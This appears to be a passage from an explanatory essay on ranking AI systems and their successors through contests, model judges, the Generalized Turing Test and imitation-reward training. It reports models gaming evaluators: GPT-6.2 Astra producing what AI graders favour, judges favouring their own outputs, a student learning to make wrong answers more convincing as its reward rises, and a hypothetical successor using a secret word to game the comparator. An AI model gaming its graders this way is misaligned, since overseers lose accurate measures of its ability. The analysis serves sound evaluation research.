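Contests avoid some of these difficulties because people can often say which of two answers they prefer without being able to write either. Bowman describes "a somewhat blunt tool" that Anthropic used to compare an old model with a new one. Contractors talked to a system that gave two answers each time and picked the better one.

To turn many such choices into ratings, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. On the scale familiar from chess, it gives the probability that A beats B as:

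P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 100-point lead means that A should win 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead means 76%. The curve is the same as in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. As with benchmarks, two systems can be compared without ever competing against each other, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

Small leads take many contests to establish. If A has a true lead of 100 points, about 50 direct contests would typically be just enough to rule out a tie. A lead of 20 points, which means winning 53% of the time, would need more than 1,100. Contests against other opponents add some information, but only to the extent that the rating model's assumptions hold.

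Voters also respond to things other than quality. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, asked people to compare anonymous answers from language models, and in the first round the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. To correct for this, they added the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headings, list items and bold passages to the rating formula, and estimated the effect of each together with the ratings. The corrected ratings predict which model would win if the two answers had the same style. The correction reduced the lead of NVIDIA's own assistant over the best model trained by AI agents from 21 points to one.

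The size of the length correction depends on the votes. In the first round, a length advantage of one standard deviation (roughly the typical size of a difference) added about 29 rating points, with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect. In the second round, it added about 68. The correction may also remove some real merit, because the extra content can make a longer answer better. It is most useful when a successor has learned to write more than its parent, since the uncorrected rating could then rise without any other improvement.

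### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In Huang and colleagues' study, a model judge's scores on one chat benchmark had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, though this covers only a small group of models.

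Judges can favour their own work, however. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the pattern. To look for a cause, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The models that recognised their own work more reliably also preferred it more strongly. These were early models, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

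A judge's preference for its own answers may be partly deserved, since they are sometimes better. Comparing its verdicts with human votes or checkable answers helps to separate deserved preference from bias. An examiner can also keep a model from judging contests that involve its own answers. This is harder when the contestants are a parent and its successor, because the parent trained the successor and may recognise the successor's style as its own. A parent acting as judge could then rank the successors most like itself above better ones that write differently.

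Contestants can also adapt to the judge. The post by thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user wanted. If a lab trains and ranks its models with similar judges, the ranking will tend to hide this problem.

### High ratings and cycles

The Bradley–Terry model gives every system one number, so its predictions can't contain a cycle, though real results can. In the table, system A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, although A and C seldom meet.

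| Pairing | Games | Actual result | Prediction from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90 | A wins 70% | A wins 65% |
| B against C | 90 | B wins 70% | B wins 65% |
| A against C | 10 | A wins 30% | A wins 77% |

The best-fitting ratings put A about 210 points above C, although C wins seven of their ten games. If all three pairs had played equally often, the systems would have had equal ratings, and the predictions would have been wrong for every pair. An examiner can detect this by comparing predicted and actual results for each pair, if every pair has played enough games. Arenas that mostly match systems with similar ratings need fewer votes, but they also collect fewer of the games that would reveal a cycle.

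By 2022, the program KataGo played the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Their first, from November 2022, exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule for computers. A later one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late to save them. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could easily beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the wins among the three form a cycle.

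Humans could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, as the Financial Times reported in February 2023. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on specially constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every one, mostly with variations on the same ring.

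KataGo's high rating correctly described its results against ordinary opponents but gave little indication of how it would do against one that had studied it in order to beat it. KataGo had learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself, and evidently it seldom exploited this mistake in them. A successor that improves by playing its parent could have the same kind of weakness, and more games between the two might never expose it. A stronger test would also pit the successor against earlier versions, unrelated systems and opponents trained to find its weaknesses.

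## Ranking two systems by imitation: the Generalized Turing Test

Two systems can also compete at imitation, with one of them acting as the judge. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts. In 1950 he asked instead whether a computer could do well in an imitation game. In the best-known version, a human judge talks to a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a person or a machine.

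People still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would show. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people think the models have passed and infer that they show signs of thinking, others agree that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that any model has passed. According to Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, reports of programs passing have had relatively little effect on AI research.

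Turing's game compares machines with people, so it can't rank two machines that both pass. The Generalized Turing Test replaces the people with a second AI system. System A imitates system B, and B tries to distinguish A from another copy of B. Mitropolsky and colleagues published the test in a May 2026 paper, which they have since revised and retitled.

### How a trial works

In half of the trials, B's hidden partner is another copy of B, which just answers B's messages. In the other half, it is A, which knows that it has to imitate B and that B will try to catch it. B may ask anything before answering "same" or "different".

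The distinguishing advantage, d(A, B), is how far B's success rate exceeds one half. It depends on two rates:

d(A, B) = ½ × (q − f)

Here q is the share of its own copies that B correctly accepts, and f is the share of A's imitations that B wrongly accepts. If B accepts 90% of its copies and 60% of A's imitations, it is right in 90% of the trials with copies and 40% of the trials with imitations. Each kind makes up half of the trials, so B is right 65% of the time overall and the advantage is 0.15. If B accepts A's imitations as often as its own copies, the advantage is zero.

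A counts as at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if this advantage is no greater than a chosen margin. A counts as strictly more intelligent if A ≥ B and B can't pass as A. Similarly, a fluent speaker of a language can usually pass for a learner, but a learner can't pass for a fluent speaker. Mitropolsky says he doesn't know what the right margin is, though a margin of 0.5 would let every system pass as every other.

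### What a successful imitation shows

The argument for the test is that a system that can imitate B can do what B does. If B could do a task that A couldn't, B could set A that task and identify A by its failure. So if B never does better than chance at telling A from B, A must be able to do everything B can. Mitropolsky compares this to pseudorandom numbers, which a short program produces but no practical algorithm can tell from truly random ones. They are safe to use for encryption or simulation because any noticeable difference in the results would be a way to detect them.

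Mitropolsky adds that the conclusion holds "at least from B's perspective", which is a large qualification. B has to think of the right task, put it into a conversation and recognise a failure. If B answers "same" or "different" by tossing a coin, its advantage is zero against everything, so a program that replies "yes" to every message counts as at least as intelligent as B. That would be reasonable if B couldn't do anything else either, but a system could be excellent at proving theorems and hopeless at this kind of judging. The argument also doesn't account for how long A takes, so an imitator can pass even if it uses a hundred times B's computing power.

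The parent judges whether its successor is at least as intelligent, but the successor has to judge the parent's imitation before anyone can call the successor strictly more intelligent. A successor can therefore meet the definition without any useful improvement. Suppose a successor is an exact copy of its parent, except that it has learned one secret word and asks for it whenever it judges. It can pass as its parent by not revealing the word, but the parent can't guess the word, so it never passes as the successor. By the definition, the successor is strictly more intelligent, even though the only thing it has gained is the secret word.

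### Why the comparison may not carry along a chain

Mitropolsky and colleagues also consider passwords, which show why transitivity is hard to get. Suppose C is a simple program that asks every visitor for a password and accepts only those who give it. B is a language model whose training data included the password, so it can pass as C. A is another language model that imitates B very well, but its training data didn't include the password. A passes as B because B doesn't ask for the password. So A ≥ B and B ≥ C, but A ≥ C is false because C always rejects A.

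The chain would hold if B had asked A to imitate C, because A would have failed there and B would have caught it. Mitropolsky and colleagues turn this observation into their main theorem on transitivity. For a final margin ε, it guarantees that C beats chance against A by at most ε under these assumptions:

- B beats chance against A by at most ε²/4, and C beats chance against B by at most ε/4.
- When B judges, it tells its partner to imitate C in at least a fraction ε of its games, and then plays C's part as judge. In its other games it does no worse than guessing.
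- B plays C's part as judge so well that its behaviour differs from the real C's by at most ε/4.
- A behaves the same when it imitates "B imitating C" as when it imitates C directly, except in at most a fraction ε/4 of cases.

For a final margin of 0.2, B may exceed chance against A by at most 0.01. The limit is this strict because B might ask for an imitation of C in only a fifth of its games. The whole excess could come from those games, where it would amount to 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. The gap between B and C, B's imperfect performance as C's stand-in, and A's inconsistency can each add at most another 0.05, for a maximum total of 0.2.

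Few experiments could measure an advantage as small as 0.01. With n trials, half of them with real copies, the standard error of the advantage is at most 1/(2√n). Lowering this limit to 0.01 takes 2,500 trials, and lowering it to 0.005, so that an advantage of 0.01 is two standard errors, takes 10,000. Mitropolsky and colleagues used 50 to 80 trials per pair, so their standard error could be as large as 0.071 for pairs with 50 trials and 0.056 for pairs with 80.

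Longer chains need tighter margins. Linking a great-grandchild to the original system with the same final margin takes two applications of the theorem, and the second has to fit within the 0.05 that the first allows. If each judge still asks for the right imitation in a fifth of its games and the allowances are split in the same way, one of the links has to stay within 0.0025. It would take 40,000 trials to bring the standard error down to that size. So a line of successors that each pass as their parents could drift a long way before a test of practical size detected it.

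Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current models meet the assumptions, and nobody trains models to ask an unknown conversation partner to imitate a third system. An earlier proof by Mitropolsky relied on a similar behavior and also let the judge consult a fresh copy of itself. Transitivity is easy to prove under a much stronger condition, in which A's probabilities for its next reply stay close to B's in every possible conversation. If the gap between A and B is at most 0.02 and the gap between B and C is at most 0.03, then the gap between A and C is at most 0.05. But no experiment can check every possible conversation.

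### Questions beforehand, and an outside judge

In one variant, A may question a copy of B before the game starts. This deals with a simple password if the copy reveals it and A thinks to ask, but it doesn't deal with more secure schemes. For example, C could hold a secret key and answer each random challenge with a code calculated from the challenge and the key. With standard cryptography, A could collect thousands of challenges and answers and still be unable to answer the next one. Mitropolsky and colleagues leave more sophisticated password attacks to future work.

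One would expect an imitator that passes without preparation to pass with it too. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this on the assumption that preparation seldom changes A's behaviour. If it does so in a fraction x of cases, B's advantage grows by at most x/2. In their experiments, preparation took Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 from clearly detectable to practically undetectable. But it made Gemini worse at imitating Mistral Large, and Ministral 8B worse at imitating Qwen3 32B. After reading ten transcripts of cases where preparation made the imitation worse, they suggest that the imitator had sometimes reduced the system it was imitating to a checklist or slogan and then performed a caricature.

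In another variant, an outside system D judges whether its partner is B, which would keep a successor from judging whether it is itself superior. Transitivity is even harder to guarantee in this variant. Even if A imitated B perfectly and B imitated C perfectly, the theorem for this case gives a final margin of 0.2 only if D runs its test for C in at least 71% of the games where it is supposed to test for B.

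The choice of D also matters a great deal. The pilot runs in which weaker judges failed to put the models in order used this variant, with ten games per combination. Claude accepted 66% of the imitations by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 49% of Gemini's, 34% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 23% of Qwen3 32B's, which is a plausible order of ability. DeepSeek and Gemini couldn't rank the imitators, because DeepSeek accepted at least 83% of the imitations by every model it judged and Gemini accepted almost none.

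### The experiment with nine models

In the main experiment, Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine prominent language models from the spring of 2026 each imitate and judge all the others. Including control games between copies of the same model, there were 2,160 trials. The judge decided when to stop, up to a limit of 40 turns, but no model used more than ten.

Three scores summarise each model's results. A model's fooling score is the share of its imitations that the other eight models accepted. Its distinguishing score is its success rate as judge, where guessing would give 0.5. Its Turing score is the average of the two. The last column of the table gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis index.

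| Model | Fooling score | Distinguishing score | Turing score | Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
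| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The two rankings of the nine models are identical except that two pairs of neighbours have swapped places. Their rank correlation is about 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. A random ordering would match the index at least this well about once in 12,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Such close agreement is surprising because the test uses no prepared questions.

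Results from nine models still don't establish that the test makes fine distinctions, because the models range from the best systems of their time to one small enough to run on a laptop. A test that could only sort them into a top four, a middle two and a bottom three, and ordered each group at random, would reach a correlation of 0.875 on average. The standard error of each Turing score is roughly 0.02, about the same as the gap between Gemini and Claude Opus. The order of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also reverses in the variant with questions beforehand. Correlations with other rankings are weaker, at 0.83 with the Arena ranking, which is based on human votes and covers eight of the models, and 0.77 with the benchmark LiveBench, which covers six. Grok is third among the eight models in the Arena ranking but sixth in the imitation games.

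The underlying comparator also ranks individual pairs poorly, which the averages don't show. At the strictest threshold, where A passes only if B's measured advantage is zero or less, A ≥ C held in just under 60% of the cases where A ≥ B and B ≥ C. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since even a perfect imitator would show a small positive advantage in nearly half of all experiments. Transitivity held more often at looser thresholds, but this is weak evidence for the test because every pair passes at a threshold of 0.5, which makes transitivity automatic.

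The comparator can also leave two systems unranked, although Mitropolsky wrote in March that any two agents are always comparable. Claude Opus accepted 39 of 40 copies of itself and 18 of Gemini's 40 imitations, while Gemini accepted 38 of 40 copies of itself and 17 of Claude's 40 imitations. The advantage is 0.26 in both cases, so no margin ranks one system above the other. With a smaller margin, neither is at least as intelligent as the other, and with a larger one they are equal.

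The test's result also depends on the length of the conversation, so it means little without the number of turns. With three turns instead of one, Claude's success at catching Gemini rose from 40% to 90%. If Claude accepted its own copies as often as in the main experiment, its advantage rose from about 0.19 to 0.44. With a margin of 0.2, Gemini would therefore pass after one turn and fail after three. Gemini's success at catching Claude also rose, from 20% to between 70% and 80%.

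No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest outside evidence concerns the judge's half of the task. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models short texts and asked each whether it had written them. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. When they had to pick the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

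Gemini and Claude did much better as judges in the imitation games than the models that Bai and colleagues tested, even though their opponents were trying to deceive them. Gemini and Claude are different and somewhat newer models, which may explain part of the gap. A more likely reason is that a judge in the imitation game can ask questions, while the models in the earlier test saw only a finished text. Claude's results improved with more turns, which fits this explanation.

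### A good imitator that judges badly

GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator of the nine, with a fooling score of 0.907, and fooled Claude Opus in all 40 of their games. As a judge it scored 0.550, barely better than guessing, because it usually answered "different". It caught about 92% of the imitators but also rejected 32 of 39 copies of itself. Ministral was also close to useless as a judge, because it accepted all 25 of its own copies and about 98% of the imitations.

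Bai and colleagues saw the same reluctance in GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, which almost never claimed a text as its own. In one explanation, it wrote that claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea. So GPT-5.4 may have judged badly because OpenAI had trained it to be cautious about such claims, in which case its low score is poor evidence about its intelligence. The comparator doesn't correct for this. GPT-5.4's advantage was about 0.06 against Gemini and 0.08 against Claude Opus. With a margin of 0.1, both rivals therefore count as at least as intelligent as GPT-5.4, mainly because GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise itself.

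How a judge tends to answer also affects the other models' scores. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every model it judged, which lowered the fooling scores of the other eight models but not its own, since it never had to fool itself. Its fooling score was 0.91 against Gemini's 0.73 overall, but 0.94 against 0.82 on the seven judges that both had to fool. If GPT-5.4 had always answered "same" as a judge, its distinguishing score would have fallen only to 0.5, but each other model's Turing score would have risen by nearly 0.06. With the same abilities, GPT-5.4 would then have dropped from third place to about fifth.

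The definition of "at least as intelligent" refers only to fooling, while the ranking that matched the index averages the scores for fooling and distinguishing. Ranking the nine models by fooling score alone gives a correlation of 0.73 with the index, and ranking them by distinguishing score alone gives 0.78. The average does better partly because GPT-5.4's strength in one role makes up for its weakness in the other. The two skills seem partly independent, so the average's higher correlation doesn't directly support the definition.

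### Style or substance

One objection is that models recognise each other by style, such as their favourite phrases, formats and ways of refusing requests, which has little to do with intelligence. Of the 2,817 transcripts that Mitropolsky and colleagues classified, 88.5% contained at least one probe of identity or style, such as a question about who made the model, and 62.6% contained substantive probes, such as problems in mathematics, logic or coding. About a third had only identity or style probes, and 7.2% had only substantive ones. Substantive probes were still far more common than in recent Turing tests with human judges, where about 3% of conversations involved logic or mathematics.

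Some of the conversations support the objection. Claude, while imitating Gemini, agreed to write a haiku about its true identity and named itself in the last line. In another game, Claude asked Gemini whether it was exaggerating its Claude-like manner. Gemini admitted that it was, and Claude answered "same" because it thought a real Claude would be that honest.

Mitropolsky and colleagues replied with further experiments in which they told the judges to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. In a second set, they also told the judges to ask the hardest questions whose answers the judges could check themselves. Most results didn't change much, so they conclude that style matters for some pairs but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

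The results for individual pairs are less reassuring. Some of the stable pairs involved judges that had caught almost nobody to begin with, so their success rates could hardly fall. Claude's success rate at catching Gemini fell from 55% to 4% under the ban on style, and recovered only to 20% with hard questions. Its rate against Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, fell from 96% to 28% and then recovered to 60%. Gemini still caught Qwen in 88% of games under the ban, but in only 60% when it had to ask hard questions. Only Ministral remained as easy to catch as before. With 25 games per pair in the new runs, changes of 10 or 20 points could be due to chance, but Claude's drops are too large to explain that way.

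So substance is enough to expose a very weak imitator, but detection among strong models seems to depend mostly on style. We should expect this because if A can solve every problem that B can set and check, B can catch A on substance only by noticing that A is too good. *Capability Inversion* (Gans, 2025) studies this possibility for machines that imitate people. A machine can perform below its abilities but not above them, so it fails when it overestimates human ability and performs "suspiciously well". Similarly, a successor that imitates its parent has to know where the parent makes mistakes, and it could be detected if it doesn't reproduce them.

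### Older objections to imitation

Ned Block raised a related problem in 1981. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, summarises his argument that a machine with a vast lookup table could pass the Turing test without any real thinking or ability to generalise. The table would list a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. Nobody could build it, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible texts of 100 words, but Block's argument was about what passing the test would show. In the generalised test, B could do no better than chance at telling a table of its own replies from itself, so the table would count as at least as intelligent as B.

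One could accept this result, because such a table would do everything B does in conversation. Memorisation is a more realistic worry when ranking actual systems. A model trained on many of B's conversations may give B's answers to familiar questions without being able to work them out as B can. A judge can expose this by asking new questions, so in practice the answer to Block's objection again depends on how good the judge is.

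The cognitive scientist Robert French objected in 1990 that the Turing test is too narrow. A judge could ask about associations that people pick up only by living a human life, such as how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal. A very intelligent being without that life would give odd answers and fail, so French concluded that the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. The same reasoning applies to any B, because every model has many small associations from its own training, and A can fail to reproduce them without being less able.

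Human judges are not very good at using such clues. Zhang and colleagues asked people whether one-word associations came from a person or a machine. They correctly identified 58% of the human answers and 47% of the machine answers, an average barely better than guessing. Simple AI judges did better than people across the study, so usable clues were present.

*Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, a 2012 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, defined an imitation game between computer programs, although Mitropolsky and colleagues describe the Turing test between arbitrary agents as something nobody had considered before. In the 2012 game, an examiner picks a program at random, another program tries to imitate it, and a judge measures how similar the two are. In the simplest version, both programs answer the same random questions, the imitator sees the other's answer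 after each one, and the judge counts how often the answers agree. The paper also suggested that programs that succeed at one level could serve as the models to imitate at the next. The newer test does add something to the basic 2012 game, because the program being imitated is also the judge.

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, a companion paper by the same researchers, warns that the difficulty of imitating a system isn't proportional to its intelligence, because some programs with no intelligence are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. The difficulty seems to depend on K, the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way, which Legg and Hutter used for their weights. For example, a program that prints a fixed list of a million random digits has a very large K but no intelligence.

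Tests of how well AI systems imitate people support the warning. Zhang and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on tasks that included conversation, image captions and guessing where people look in a picture. They found almost no correlation between how well a system passed for human and how well it performed on conventional measures. The older chatbot Blenderbot was a slightly better imitator than ChatGPT-3.5. In conversations between two machines, judges took Blenderbot for a person 67% of the time, more often than they recognised real people talking to each other as human.

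This finding doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.97, because the tasks differ in ways that probably matter. The judges in these tests saw finished answers and couldn't ask anything, so they couldn't set a problem that Blenderbot would have failed. Many of the systems were also built for a single task and weren't instructed to deceive anyone. But the comparison suggests that the link between imitation and ability comes from the questioning. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* uses imitation as a training reward, which calls for caution because its judge reads a single answer and can't ask a follow-up question.

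## Training a weaker model to pass for a stronger one

If passing as B requires being able to do what B does, then training a weak model to pass as a strong one should make the weak model more capable. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* tested this in October 2026. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with about 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model, was both the judge and the model to imitate.

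The experiment covered commonsense multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (KodCode) and writing database queries (Spider). In each run, the student went through 1,000 training questions twice and wrote four answers to each question each time. DeepSeek read each answer and judged whether it had written the answer itself. For the first three subjects, it was instructed not to judge whether the answer was better in general. For database queries, it was asked whether it would plausibly have produced the answer. DeepSeek never saw the correct answers, and they did not affect the reward. They were used only to measure the student's accuracy on about 1,000 or more held-out questions per subject.

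### One update

DeepSeek had to reply 1 for "mine" or 0 for "not mine", and the reward was the logarithm of its probability of replying 1. The table shows one update with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability that the judge claims it | Reward (natural logarithm) | Standardized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.51 | +1.24 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −1.20 | +0.49 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.27 |
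| 4 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.46 |

The last column is calculated from the mean of the four rewards, −1.65, and their standard deviation, 0.92. The update then makes answers 1 and 2 more likely and answers 3 and 4 less likely.

Because of the logarithm, the difference between two answers' rewards depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Answer 3's probability is only 10 percentage points above answer 4's but three times as high, so their rewards differ by more than those of answers 1 and 2. In a short pilot on mathematics and programming, this reward raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 9.0 for the plain probability and 7.3 for a yes-or-no reward, with standard errors of about 2 points.

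### The gains in accuracy

The student got better at passing as DeepSeek in all 12 runs, three per subject. For database queries, DeepSeek's average probability of claiming the student's answer as its own rose from 66% to 78%. For common-sense questions, it rose only from 18% to 22%, but DeepSeek rarely claimed even its own answers there.

The student's accuracy on the held-out tests also rose, by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 percentage points in the four subjects. It rose in every run, and even the smallest gain, 3.5 points in one programming run, was statistically significant.

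For comparison, the same student was also trained in three ways based on correct answers. In the first, it learned to reproduce DeepSeek's answers. In the second, the reward was the probability DeepSeek assigned to an answer being correct. In the third, a program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out tests, in percent.

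| Subject | Before training | Imitation reward | Copying answers | Judged correctness | Checking program | DeepSeek itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.9 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.7 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 96.3 |
| Programming | 38.8 | 44.3 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 67.1 |
| Database queries | 47.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 40.6 | 59.0 | 78.2 |

The imitation reward came within 3.1 points of the best method in every subject. These results don't establish a ranking of the methods, because repeated runs of one method often differed by as much as the methods did. The 40.6% for database queries is the average of two runs of about 61% and one that scored zero because of its answer format.

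The student closed between a fifth and a half of its gap to DeepSeek. More than half of each gain came in the first quarter of training, and quite different rewards led to similar accuracy. This suggests the training mostly brought out abilities the student already had or nearly had, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

### Why resemblance brought accuracy

DeepSeek claimed correct answers more readily than wrong ones. On questions that the student answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the correct answers received the higher average reward 71% of the time in common sense, 83% in mathematics, 78% in programming and 90% in database queries. These figures come from one run per subject.

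This pattern could arise without DeepSeek responding to correctness, if correct answers happened to look more like its own. The experiment tested this by changing each of 100 correct answers per subject just enough to make it wrong. In mathematics, for example, a final answer of 796 became 797. A separate change left the answer correct but added a line such as "Candidate response" at the top.

Making the answer wrong typically reduced DeepSeek's probability of claiming it by a factor of 3.5 in common sense, 12 in mathematics, 17 in programming and 72 in database queries. The added line typically raised or lowered the probability by a factor of about two, so correctness mattered more than this particular change of format.

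A single added line is a weak test of style, though, because it doesn't change the answer's wording or structure. In mathematics and common sense, the answers that were made wrong still included working that led to the original answer, so DeepSeek may have rejected them for the contradiction rather than the error. Thirty of the 100 database queries were made wrong by adding an odd clause that made them return nothing, and DeepSeek may have found that clause unlike its own work.

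A statistical analysis of the training answers measured 22 surface features, such as length, formatting and hedging words. Correctness explained 14% to 20% of the variation in reward beyond what these features and the question's difficulty explained. The surface features explained only 1% to 5% beyond what correctness explained.

DeepSeek may treat its own answers as likely to be correct, so asking whether it wrote an answer would partly amount to asking whether the answer is correct. When DeepSeek was asked directly whether answers were correct, the probabilities it gave rose and fell with those it had given for authorship. Asking about correctness identified correct answers somewhat better than asking about authorship in common sense and mathematics, and about equally well in the other subjects. If the goal is to train accurate successors, there is therefore no obvious reason to ask the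 parent about authorship instead of correctness.

Both questions do have an advantage over a checking program that gives only 1 or 0. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, or all four are right, the program gives them the same score and the student learns nothing from them. Depending on the subject, the program gave all four answers the same score in 74% to 93% of groups, while the imitation rewards were identical in at most 1.1%.

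The extra differences in reward contain some useful information. In one programming run, all four programs failed in 951 of the 2,000 groups, but in 259 of those groups some programs passed more of the hidden tests than others. When one program passed more tests than another in its group, it had the higher reward 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This partial credit is weak, but it may explain why the imitation reward did slightly better than the checking program on common sense and database queries.

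### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its probabilities. The experiment tested whether the method works without them by replacing DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and querying it ten times about each answer. The reward was the logarithm of (m + 1)/12, where m is the number of times GPT-5 Mini claimed the answer. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when m is zero.

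In the single run on each subject, accuracy rose by 13.3 points in common sense, 6.9 in programming and 15.6 in database queries. In mathematics it fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, while the share of answers that GPT-5 Mini attributed to itself rose from 85% to 88%. The student had started writing its final answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, which the scoring program didn't accept.

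Some of the rejected answers may have been mathematically right, so the student probably lost less ability than the fall suggests. But it had stopped giving answers in the required form, and the reward did nothing to prevent this. GPT-5 Mini judged each answer as a whole and had claimed most of them from the start, so the reward had little room to improve anything.

The same weakness appeared without imitation, in the database run that scored zero. That run used DeepSeek's judgments of correctness, and 1,030 of its 1,034 test answers surrounded the query with prose that the scoring program didn't accept. A format check in the reward would probably prevent both failures. But the failures were visible only because an independent program scored the answers. A parent that relied on GPT-5 Mini's claims alone would have mistaken the mathematics run for a modest success.

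### The ceiling set by the judge

None of the students came close to overtaking DeepSeek, so the experiment doesn't settle whether this method can produce a successor better than its judge. The reward gives reason to doubt it, because if DeepSeek recognised its own work perfectly, the student would score best by copying DeepSeek, including its errors. On a problem that DeepSeek usually gets wrong in a characteristic way, it would identify the familiar mistake as its own and reject the correct solution, so training would teach the student the mistake.

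An imperfect judge could allow the student to do better than that. Suppose a judge solves 67% of a set of problems but tends to claim correct solutions as its own, even on problems it gets wrong. The reward would then favour correct solutions on all the problems, and a student that found enough of them could exceed 67%. This requires the judge to be better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Asking it directly whether an answer is correct would use the same ability.

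The judge's imperfections can also lower the ceiling. By the end of one mathematics run, DeepSeek judged about 46% of the student's answers to be its own. In a check before training, it had correctly recognized 43% of its own answers. The two figures come from different samples, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the student had become about as convincing as DeepSeek. Under this one-question version of the Generalized Turing Test, the student would count as at least as intelligent as DeepSeek. However, it scored 67.4% on the held-out test, about 29 points below DeepSeek.

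Training doesn't stop at this point, because the reward keeps rising if the student finds answers that the judge is even more likely to claim than its own. These answers aren't necessarily more accurate. On the student's second pass through the training questions, its average probability of passing as DeepSeek rose in all 12 runs, but its accuracy fell in two. For database queries, DeepSeek's probability of claiming a wrong query rose from 36–40% to 47–49%, while its probability of claiming a correct one stayed near 95%. Some of the wrong queries may have become closer to correct, or the student may have learned to make its mistakes more convincing.

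The effect of the reward also depends on whom the student imitates. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to train models to write like particular users of chatbots and Reddit. An AI judge compared each generated message with the user's earlier ones and scored how well it would pass for the real user's. The resulting models did better than models trained by other methods in both AI and human evaluations. But writing like those users doesn't require surpassing them at anything.

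### Training the imitator and the judge together

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* trained only the imitator. The paper describes training the imitator and judge jointly, in competition with each other, as the "holy grail" of this approach. *The Generalized Turing Test* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Mitropolsky and colleagues, had suggested training models through repeated cycles of imitation and detection. Better imitations would force the judge to ask better questions, which would force the imitator to improve.

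There is good evidence that a judge should keep learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small student models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. A judge learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's, and the judge's score for each student answer was the student's reward. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the judge kept learning, but when Ye and colleagues stopped updating the judge, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing excessively long answers.

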